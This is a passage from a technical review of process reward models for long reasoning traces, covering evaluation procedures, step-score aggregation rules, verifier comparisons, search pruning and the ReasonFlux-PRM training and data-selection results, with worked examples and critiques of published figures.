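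Hard2Verify is closer to current use. Experts labelled each step in leading 2025 models' answers to recent olympiad-level problems, many of which ask for a proof. A verifier has to judge each step and the whole answer, and locate the first error. The mistakes are real, but the labelled texts are final responses, which leave out the models' false starts.

None of these three benchmarks contains long traces in which the policy corrects itself. DeltaBench does, but according to *When the Chain Breaks*, its labels omit errors that the policy later corrected. DeltaBench also selects traces with wrong answers, which leaves few successful repairs for a verifier to recognise. Yang and colleagues' comparison of repaired and error-free solutions comes closer to the right test.

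### A test for one PRM and one policy

Anyone planning to use a PRM on a reasoning model can test that pair directly with the following procedure, which would distinguish the main causes of failure.

1. Collect traces from the target policy, at the settings and length limit that it will have in use. Label them for the quantity that the PRM is supposed to predict. If that is correctness, use people or a strong judge that reads the whole trace. If it is value, sample continuations from the target policy itself.

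2. Build three sets of traces with right answers, matched for difficulty and length. The traces in one set have no errors, those in another have mistakes that the policy repaired, and those in the last have mistakes that it never repaired. A PRM that rejects the repaired set is treating every mistake as final. One that accepts all three sets equally is probably predicting the answer. Look at the step scores as well as the verdict on the trace. In the six-step example, steps 3 and 4 should score low, and steps 5 and 6 should score high if the PRM is meant to credit repairs.

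3. Divide the traces by length and compare the sets within each group. This takes more data than most studies have used. If a PRM accepts 90% of error-free traces and 80% of repaired ones, 200 traces in each set would measure the difference to within about 7 percentage points. With four length groups of 50 traces each, the margin within a group grows to about 14 points. At DeltaBench's cost of roughly $15 per trace, labelling all three sets of 200 would cost $9,000.

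4. Change the presentation without changing the reasoning. Replace special characters with plain ones, alter the spacing, or delete "Wait" from step 5 of the example, while keeping the step boundaries fixed. Then compare the change in scores with the usual gap between right and wrong steps. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, made changes of this kind to 4,687 short solutions, and found that adding redundant steps or reordering independent ones weakened the link between score and correctness for four of five PRMs. The fifth had only a weak link to begin with.

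5. Refit the threshold on some of the problems and test it on the others. Suppose right steps used to score about 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4, but on the new traces they score 0.6 and 0.3. An old threshold of 0.65 would reject most right steps, while a new one of 0.45 would separate them again. Report the results with both thresholds, along with the chance that a random right step outscores a random wrong one, which doesn't depend on any threshold. If that chance is close to one half, the PRM can't tell right steps from wrong ones on these traces, and no threshold will fix it.

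## Combining step scores and choosing between long answers

A PRM scores each step of an answer, but best-of-N selection needs a single number for the whole answer. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns the step scores into that number. Two rules can choose different answers even with the same PRM and the same candidates.

### Four rules and one repaired mistake

For a trace with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the four common rules are

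$$S_{\min} = \min_t r_t, \qquad S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad S_{\text{last}} = r_T.$$

Best-of-N then keeps the answer whose trace has the highest $S$.

Suppose a PRM gives the six-step trace the scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95. The scores fall at the double count and rise again at the repair. A second trace makes the same mistake in more confident words and stops after four steps with the answer 2733. The PRM only partly detects the mistake this time, and its scores are 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6.

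| Rule | Repaired trace (right answer) | Unrepaired trace (wrong answer) | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Product | 0.008 | 0.325 | Wrong |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.775 | Wrong |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.6 | Right |

Only the last-step rule picks the right answer. The other three rules penalize a trace for a mistake that no longer affects its answer, and the penalty grows as the PRM gets better at detecting that mistake.

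The last-step rule ignores every score but the last, so a trace that reached 2418 through two errors that cancel could score as well as a sound one. A PRM used this way is close to an ORM, and the step labels it was trained on matter only through their effect on the last step's score. The rule also fails if the PRM predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, because step 6 then scores low too.

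### Matching the rule to the meaning of the score

Multiplying step scores makes sense when each one estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, but not when each one is a value, the policy's chance of success from that point. In a flawless solution to a hard problem, the values might rise from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.8 and finally 1. The product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3, so both penalise the solution because its chance of success was low at the start. The last value already takes into account everything the policy has worked out.

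Zhang and colleagues made this argument and tested it. The last-step rule gave better answers than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but worse answers for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported much the same contrast between PRM800K and Math-Shepherd labels. Jia and colleagues took the minimum for PRMs whose scores are not probabilities.

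In most published comparisons, the choice among the usual rules for combining step scores matters little. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among eight answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the last step's score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product. These differences were not statistically significant. Adding up the scores, which rewards extra steps, gave 67.6%, and taking the highest score, which ignores every error, gave 68.8%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found a difference of at most one point between using the last step and using the product. All of these comparisons used short solutions, which rarely correct an earlier mistake, so the rules are less likely to favor different answers.

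The rules may also agree because some PRMs no longer evaluate the reasoning process. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, each gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of answers. For those answers, the minimum and last-step rules give the same number.

Another option is to combine the scores with a vote. Each answer $a$ receives the total score of the traces that reached it:

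$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, S_i.$$

*SCAN* found that voting weighted by the minimum step score beat using the minimum alone. In the example, two repaired traces would outvote the single wrong trace if votes were weighted by the mean (0.66 each against 0.775), but it would take seven if they were weighted by the minimum.

### False alarms in long traces

A PRM sometimes gives a sound step a low score. Suppose it does so for 2% of sound steps, independently, and that one low score is enough to flag a trace. The chance of flagging a completely sound trace of $T$ steps is then

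$$1 - 0.98^T,$$

which is 18% at 10 steps, 64% at 50 and 87% at 100. To flag at most 10% of sound 150-step traces, the PRM could misjudge only about one sound step in 1,400.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A PRM that misjudges some notation will probably flag every step that uses it, so the alarms concentrate in fewer traces and the share of flagged traces is lower than the formula gives. Larger steps also reduce this share, provided the error rate per step stays the same. At 2% per step, a trace divided into 16 sections has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm.

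Best-of-N has no threshold, but a long trace still has more chances to receive one very low score. The product penalizes long traces even when no step scores low. A hundred steps at 0.99 multiply to 0.37, while ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60. The mean removes this bias but dilutes errors. In a trace of 150 steps scored 0.95, lowering one score to 0.1 moves the mean only from 0.950 to 0.944.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how easily the product's bias toward shorter answers changes which answer is chosen. It tested seven scoring models on sets of 32 answers to GSM8K and MATH problems, generated by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Zheng deleted one step from one answer, replaced another answer in the set with the shortened copy, and rescored it. The chosen answer changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, $\big(\prod_t r_t\big)^{1/T}$, for every scoring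 model on both datasets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For Qwen's PRM the difference was only one or two points.

Greater stability did not make the choices more accurate. When Qwen's PRM scored the original answers, the product and the geometric mean picked different traces for 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the product was right on 372 problems and the geometric mean on 369. A bias towards short traces may even improve accuracy, because wrong traces tend to be longer, even if the rule is no better at judging the reasoning. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one AIME problem, wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300.

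### Four verifiers in fourteen domains

Given the problems with combining step scores, a verifier that judges the whole answer at once may be the better choice. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches under the same conditions by training an ORM and a PRM in both discriminative and generative form. The discriminative PRM used the minimum rule. The generative verifiers learned from checks written by a larger model. They wrote several checks of each solution and scored it by the average probability of a final "Yes".

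In mathematics, the results mostly agreed with earlier work. When verifiers trained on PRM800K chose among up to 16 answers, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. However, these ORMs were unusual in that they also learned from step labels, because Lee and colleagues counted a training solution as right only if people had marked every step right.

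The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, health, history and engineering. The 84,098 training solutions came from *VersaPRM* (2025), an earlier multi-domain PRM, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled their steps. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each verifier chose among 16 solutions.

| Policy | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
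|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The discriminative PRM's advantage over the ORM disappeared, and the generative ORM was best for every policy. It also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones.

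Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative PRM is not competitive. It did do worse than the generative ORM, but with 16 solutions to choose from, it did about as well as the discriminative verifiers. Averaged over the five policies, it scored 65.5%, compared with 65.6% for the discriminative ORM and 65.4% for the discriminative PRM. With only two or four solutions, it did worse than both discriminative verifiers.

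The generative ORM leads by nearly four points but uses much more compute. It took 0.0571 seconds to score one solution, over a hundred times as long as the 0.0005 seconds either discriminative verifier took. The generative PRM was faster than the generative ORM, at 0.0306 seconds, because it stops at the first error it finds.

The aggregation rule can't explain the PRM's results. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with all four rules, and the minimum was best or within 0.03 points of the best for every policy with 16 solutions. The mean was usually the worst, by up to 2.5 points.

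### Why a PRM's error should grow with length

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer ORMs for long traces. Let $u_t$ be the true chance that step $t$ is right, given that all the earlier steps are right, and let $r_t$ be the PRM's estimate of it. They assume that a right last step implies that every earlier step is right. The true chance that the answer is right is then $\prod_t u_t$, the PRM's estimate is $\prod_t r_t$, and the error of the estimate on a logarithmic scale is a sum:

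$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log r_t - \log u_t\big).$$

Each term consists of an average error and random noise $\xi_t$. The theorem makes three assumptions about the noise:

- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least $\sigma^2$.
- The noise in two steps is uncorrelated if they are more than $k$ steps apart. For closer steps the covariance may be negative, but no lower than $-\rho$.
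- The noise is large enough that neighbouring errors can't cancel it, which means $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$.

The mean squared error is at least the variance of the summed noise, because the remaining part is a squared bias and can't be negative. That variance is the sum of the individual variances, at least $\sigma^2 T$, plus twice the covariances between pairs of steps. At most $kT$ pairs are close enough to be correlated, so these subtract at most $2k\rho T$. Therefore

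$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

For example, with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and no correlation, the typical error from noise is 0.26 at 7 steps and 1.22 at 150, so the PRM's estimate would typically be off by a factor of 1.3 for the short trace and 3.4 for the long one. A generative PRM that samples one written check adds noise of at least $\tau^2$ per step, which raises the bound to $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)T$. The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on $T$.

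The ORM result is much weaker than it looks because Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of an ORM's error has a bound that doesn't depend on length. The question at issue is whether an ORM judges a 150-step trace as reliably as a 7-step one, and only an experiment can answer it. The PRM theorem also concerns the product of step scores, while the experiments used the minimum. The theorem assumes that if the last step is right, the earlier steps are too. This excludes traces that fix an earlier mistake, so the theorem applies to accumulating noise but not to self-correction.

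The experimental support is mixed. When Lee and colleagues grouped the MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs as solutions got longer. They also correlated the average solution length in each domain with each verifier's gain over majority voting, and found −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 domains, only the generative PRM's correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance.

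### Recovered traces and filtered training data

Lee and colleagues give self-correction as another reason for the PRMs' weakness. They selected the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and called them "aha" solutions, in which the policy recovers from a mistake. The PRMs accepted fewer of these than the ORMs did, and the 7-billion-parameter PRMs accepted fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones.

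This result could also be interpreted the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues used what appears to be the same group, 521 of the 3,400 solutions, as examples of flawed reasoning that a good PRM should reject. The labels stop at the first error, so they don't show whether a solution corrected its mistake or reached the right answer by luck. Every answer in the group is right, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score on Lee and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues' ORMs had learned to accept only solutions without errors, and may have accepted more of this group because they missed the errors. The larger PRMs may have been better at finding them.

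The ORMs were using the reasoning in some way, not just recognising right answers. Their scores on this test dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. However, this drop doesn't show that the ORMs can recognise a repair.

The evidence about training data is more convincing. Lee and colleagues kept a written check for training the generative PRM only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. For the generative ORM, only the final verdict had to match. A longer solution has more steps where a verdict can differ from the label. If each verdict matched 95% of the time, 60% of checks on error-free 10-step solutions would pass the PRM's filter, but only 8% on error-free 50-step ones. In the experiment, 28% of solutions passed the PRM's filter and 51% passed the ORM's. In engineering, where solutions were often long,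 the figures were 13.5% and 37%.

The generative PRM therefore learned from solutions shorter than those in the test. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many steps the average solution would have to gain or lose for the two sets of lengths to match. The distance was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 after the ORM's filter and 3.1 after the PRM's. The generative PRM also gained least over majority voting in the domains with the largest mismatch.

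Length can't be the whole explanation. A looser filter kept 45.5% of solutions and cut the distance to 2.0, but accuracy with 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Noisy labels may account for part of the discriminative PRM's weakness outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped labels in PRM800K, the PRM's performance fell steeply, and better step labels on MMLU-Pro raised its accuracy by one point.

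All four verifiers were trained by supervised fine-tuning of adapters, which are small sets of added weights, rather than the whole model. Full training or reinforcement learning might change the ranking. Most of the solutions were also short by the standards of reasoning models, since the longest of eight length groups began at 14 steps. Above all, the discriminative PRM learned nothing from steps after the first error, and the model that wrote the generative PRM's training checks was told to stop there. The experiments are good evidence against PRMs built on the first-error rule, but they didn't test PRMs trained to recognise repairs.

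### Choosing among reasoning models' answers

Two verifiers can choose answers about equally well but differ in how well they find errors. Zhang and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter PRM and ORM from Alibaba. When choosing among eight short solutions, the PRM was right 69.3% of the time and the ORM 68.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests error-finding, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. Step labels may not be worth collecting if the verifier will only be used for best-of-N selection.

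Neither verifiers that score steps nor those that score whole answers are reliable on long traces from an unfamiliar policy. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had seven existing verifiers choose among 32 answers from Qwen3-8B on problems from six contest mathematics sets. A random choice was right 46.4% of the time and a majority vote 54.2%. Only EurusPRM beat the vote, by less than a percentage point. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 52.3% and Math-Shepherd's PRM 46.7%. AceMath-7B-RM, which scores whole answers, reached 48.1%, so scoring the whole answer does not solve the problem by itself.

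Yu and colleagues' own verifier reached 58.8%. It is a small model that takes as input Qwen3-8B's internal activations at the end of each step. They trained it on Qwen3-8B's own traces, labelling every step by whether the final answer was right. The verifier averages the step scores, which suits these labels because every score predicts the same outcome, and averaging noisy predictions tends to reduce the noise. Because the verifier was trained on the same policy it judged, the comparison with the others is weak evidence of how well it would transfer to other policies.

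### Discarding a branch before its repair

Step-level search chooses between traces before they are finished, so it can't use the last score. In the worked example, the trace that is about to correct itself scores 0.1 after step 4, and the other scores 0.6. If the search keeps only the higher-scoring trace at that point, it discards the one that leads to the right answer, and no aggregation rule applied later can recover it.

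The risk grows with the number of steps. If a search has a 1% chance at each step of losing its last promising prefix, it still has one after 7 steps 93% of the time, but after 150 steps only 22% of the time. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derived a bound of this form for searches that keep one prefix at a time. They treat each PRM score as the true value plus a bias and random noise. When hopeless prefixes outnumber promising ones, the highest score often belongs to a hopeless prefix whose error happens to raise its score. Keeping $w$ prefixes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the search can still lose every promising prefix if $w$ hopeless ones outscore them all.

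Their analysis counts a prefix as hopeless only if no continuation reaches the right answer. A policy that can correct itself produces few such prefixes, so keeping a flawed one rules out a right answer less often than the theory suggests. The search can still waste most of its compute on prefixes that rarely lead to the right answer. As a remedy, Joo and Klabjan keep high-scoring prefixes that differ from one another, so that one systematic error in the PRM is less likely to determine the whole selection. This improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average.

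Experiments on short solutions show little benefit from searching by steps. Cinquin and colleagues found that the best form of beam search reached 71.9% and generated considerably more text than best-of-8, which reached 72.7%. A likely cause is that search depends on the PRM's scores for earlier steps, which they found to be less correlated with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

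A search that can return to branches it has set aside still relies on the same unreliable scores to decide whether to return. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends such backtracking methods for complex tasks where errors have serious consequences. But in Cinquin and colleagues' tests, a method that always continued from the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0%, partly because it stopped at the first solution it completed.

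Early pruning can work on long traces if it is lenient. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) generated 64 first steps for each problem, kept the 16 that Qwen's PRM scored highest, and took a majority vote among the completed answers. This matched the accuracy of voting among all 64 with under 30% of the tokens. Some of that saving probably has little to do with the PRM, since extra votes add little accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, going from 16 to 32 answers raised majority-vote accuracy by only about one point.

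Liang and colleagues started 64 traces and, whenever the processor's memory filled up, dropped the one with the lowest average step score so far. They trained the scorer on the same policy's traces, again labelling every step by the final answer. On problems from the HMMT, a hard student contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 57.9% with an ordinary majority vote to 64.2%, and the time per problem fell from 2,055 to 856 seconds. Because the method uses a running average, a temporary mistake late in a trace has little effect. After 100 steps at 0.95, two steps at 0.1 lower the average only to 0.93, so the policy has time to correct itself. A mistake early in a trace lowers the average more. The six-step trace would have an average of 0.525 after step 4, well below the wrong trace's 0.775.

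## Training a verifier on the whole trace

A verifier that scores a finished trace can take account of later repairs, which the policy hasn't yet written when a search drops a branch early. Zou and colleagues built ReasonFlux-PRM (NeurIPS 2025) to score reasoning models' finished traces. It scores each step of the thinking trajectory in light of the final response, and also scores the whole trace's strategy. They call such a PRM *trajectory-aware*.

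### Judging a finished trace and judging a prefix

Let $f$ be the text that follows a prefix $h_t$. A prefix verifier computes $R(h_t)$, while a verifier for finished traces computes $G(h_t, f)$. For ReasonFlux-PRM, $f$ contains the final response but not the later thinking steps. Suppose both verifiers learn from the same labels by minimising squared error. With unlimited data, the prefix verifier's score would be the average of the other verifier's scores over all the ways the trace might continue:

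$$R(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(h_t, f) \mid h_t\big].$$

Suppose the label for the six-step trace is whether the final answer is right. A verifier that sees the finished trace can give a score of 1 after step 4 if the policy went on to reach 2418, and 0 if it stopped at 2733. The best estimate a prefix verifier can give, which sees only the steps so far, is 0.125 for the weak corrector and 0.875 for the strong one.

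Including the later steps helps with choosing among complete answers, filtering training data and rewarding complete traces in reinforcement learning. During a live search, those steps haven't been generated yet. A search could finish every candidate before scoring it, but with five candidates at each of 150 steps, that would take 750 continuations for one answer. A verifier's scores also no longer measure value when its input includes the end of the trace.

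Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, measured how much the later steps help. Their verifier reads each solution once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed, and a small network sets the weight $\sigma_t$ of each reading:

$$r_t = \sigma_t\, R(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) + (1 - \sigma_t)\, R(s_t \mid x, s_{>t}).$$

Reading each solution both forward and in reverse raised the average ProcessBench score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 24.6 to 30.2. Reading twice takes twice the computation, so the two-way verifier was also compared with an average of two forward-reading verifiers. It chose better answers in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6 percentage points. Forward reading was more accurate near the end of a solution and reverse reading near the beginning, where each has the most context.

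One of their examples uses the sequence with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_{n+1} = 2a_n + 1$. The solution correctly lists the next terms as 3, 7 and 15, guesses the formula $2n - 1$ instead of $2^n - 1$, and then "proves" the guess by induction. Every step scored at least 0.99 in the forward reading, but in the reverse reading the guess scored 0.29 and the last two steps scored under 0.1. The guess contradicts the first step, since it makes the third term 5 instead of 7, so a more capable forward reader could have caught the error. Some of the gain therefore probably reflects the weakness of small verifiers, not information missing from the prefix. The test solutions averaged only three to seven steps, so the results provide little evidence about long traces.

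### How older PRMs scored thinking trajectories

Before building their own PRM, Zou and colleagues tested existing ones on thinking traces. They took 1,000 problems from s1k, a small training set of hard problems with long traces, and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces by DeepSeek-R1 and by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. When they averaged the step scores of each trace, the two models' averages overlapped heavily, although R1's tended to be higher. The two models were easier to tell apart when the PRM scored only their final responses. The overlap is a failure of the PRM only if one model wrote better traces, which the experiment didn't establish.

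A more practical test used PRMs to choose training data. Zou and colleagues ranked 59,000 Gemini traces with each of four PRMs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000. They tested the resulting models on two years of AIME problems, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy with the PRM-selected traces ranged from 30.3% to 44.1%, compared with 35.0% for 1,000 random traces and 46.7% for the 1,000 examples that people had chosen for s1k. No PRM's selection beat the human-chosen set on any test, and only the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's selection matched it on one.

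Scoring only the final responses with that PRM raised the average from 44.1% to 45.5%. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that older PRMs are better suited to tidy solutions. The evidence is slight, since the gain is about eight more correct answers out of 743.

The PRMs may also have selected the wrong problems, even if they scored every trace accurately. The traces in the pool answer different problems, so ranking the traces also ranks the problems. Easy problems tend to produce confident, correct steps that score highly, but a model may learn little from a training set full of them.

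### Three scores for each step

ReasonFlux-PRM learns from step labels that combine three scores. Let $s_t$ be a step of the thinking trajectory and $a_t$ the step with the same number in the final response $a$.

- **Alignment** measures how similar the step is to its counterpart in the response:

$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}\big(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\big).$$

- **Quality** is GPT-4o's rating of the step's logical soundness, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response:

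$$r_t^{\text{qual}} = J(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a).$$

- **Coherence** compares the step's similarity to the previous step with that of a set $\mathcal{N}$ of steps from unrelated traces:

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is an encoder that turns text into a vector, "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The quality score is meant to protect useful steps that the final response leaves out.

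A softmax function gives each score $r_t^k$ a weight that grows with the score itself:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_t^k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(r_t^k)}{\sum_j \exp(r_t^j)}.$$

Suppose a step scores 0.5 for alignment, 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for coherence. The weights are 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21, and the reward is 0.60, compared with a plain mean of 0.50. The rule gives the most weight to a step's highest-scoring component. It also treats the three components alike, so the reward would still be 0.60 if the step scored 0.9 for alignment, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence. A false step on the right topic can therefore get as high a reward as a sound step that the response doesn't mention.

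The example assumes that all three scores lie between 0 and 1, but coherence is the logarithm of a ratio and has no such limits. Suppose a step has a similarity of 0.7 to the previous one, and ten unrelated steps each have a similarity of 0.2. Coherence is then 2.70 if $\tau = 0.1$ and −1.80 if $\tau = 1$. With alignment and quality still at 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 2.27 for $\tau = 0.1$, nearly all of it from coherence, and 0.64 for $\tau = 1$. The step scores in the paper's worked examples all lie between 0 and 1, so Zou and colleagues may have rescaled coherence, but their formulas don't include any rescaling.

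The alignment formula also assumes that the thinking trajectory and the final response have the same number of steps, which is rarely true. A final response for the six-step trace might have four lines: the sums of the multiples of 3, 5 and 15, and the combined total. The published formula pairs steps by number, so it would compare step 3, the false total of 2733, with the line about multiples of 15. Step 5, which finds that sum, would have no counterpart. Comparing each step with its most similar line would solve this.

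A larger problem is that alignment rewards similarity to the final response even when that response is wrong. When a policy finds a correct solution, abandons it and answers wrongly, the steps towards the wrong answer get higher alignment scores. Even in a correct trace, a valid calculation can lose credit because the final response uses another method, as in the capacitor problem. The quality score should counteract this, but it depends on GPT-4o, which is also given the final response and judged repaired mistakes unreliably in Yang and colleagues' tests.

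### A score for the strategy

The label for the whole trace depends on whether another model can use its strategy. Zou and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. GPT-4o summarises the thinking trajectory and final response as a short list of reasoning steps, called a template.
2. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tries to solve the problem $N$ times by following the template.
3. The label is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer:

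$$r^{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y^{(j)} \text{ is correct}\big].$$

The label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so six successes in eight attempts give a label of 0.75. Zou and colleagues used five attempts, which allows only six possible labels. A template with a true success rate of 0.5 would often be labeled 0.2 or 0.8 by chance.

Unlike alignment, this score uses the known right answer. It also separates a plan from its execution, so a trace with a sound method and an arithmetic slip can still score well. For the six-step trace, a template might be "add the multiples of 3 and of 5, then subtract the multiples of 15." The small model would probably reach the right answer, and the temporary mistake in steps 3 and 4 would not lower the score.

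However, the score doesn't subtract how often the small model succeeds without the template. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the template, the trace gets 0.75, mostly because the problem is easy. For much the same reason, Setlur and colleagues objected to using value as a reward. This bias towards easy problems matters less in reinforcement learning, which compares answers to the same problem. But when the PRM ranks traces from thousands of different problems, it could favour traces from the easy ones.

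The template can also contain more than a strategy, because the instructions allow GPT-4o to include calculations, corrections and the final conclusion. If a template contains the answer, the small model can copy it, and the score then measures little more than whether the original answer was right.

### From labels to a single reward

ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both kinds of label, so using it requires neither GPT-4o nor new attempts at the problem. Its training loss is

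$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t^{\text{step}} - r_t^{\text{step}}\big)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}}\,\big(\hat r^{\text{final}} - r^{\text{final}}\big)^2,$$

where hats mark the PRM's predictions and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between steps and strategy. Zou and colleagues trained versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on traces from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of R1's outputs. The paper's introduction gives the size of the training set as 10,000 traces, but its appendix describes only 1,000.

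To rank finished traces, they take the mean of the predicted step scores, $\bar r^{\text{step}}$, and add the predicted strategy score with a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\hat r = \bar r^{\text{step}} + \alpha\, \hat r^{\text{final}}.$$

With an average step score of 0.60, a strategy score of 0.75 and $\alpha = 1$, the total is 1.35.

For reinforcement learning, they mix this total with the usual outcome reward $r_{\text{out}}$, which depends on whether the answer is right:

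$$r_{\text{new}} = (1 - \beta)\, r_{\text{out}} + \beta\, \hat r.$$

If $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a large $\beta$ can give a wrong answer a higher combined reward than a right one. At $\beta = 0.8$, a right answer with $\hat r = 0.9$ gets 0.92, while a wrong one with $\hat r = 1.35$ gets 1.08. The appendix describes a more extreme version, in which the PRM's reward replaces the outcome reward altogether.

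The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The paper's formula applies the result to every token of the answer. Step scores therefore affect training only through their average, so training reinforces or discourages a mistake and the step that repairs it by the same amount.

### Choosing data for a smaller model

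In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 traces chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved after training on each set.

| Who or what chose the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 34.1 |
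| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 | 44.1 |
| The same, final responses only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| People (s1k) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 | 46.7 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 | 51.4 |

The abstract reports an average gain of 12.1% from fine-tuning but doesn't name the baseline. No single row is 12.1 points behind ReasonFlux-PRM. The closest match is the average of the other seven rows, which is 12.0 points lower, but it includes random choice and two PRMs that did worse than random. The gain over the human-chosen examples is 4.7 points.

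The AIME results provide little evidence. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the lead over the human-chosen set is two problems. AIME 2025 has 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 points, and the result is a tie. On GPQA-Diamond the lead is 12 questions, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. The MATH-500 result is the strongest of the four, with a lead of 30 problems, or about two and a half standard errors. Even that calculation leaves out the variation between fine-tuning runs.

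Zou and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight of the strategy score, and tested the resulting models on the same benchmarks.

| Test | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

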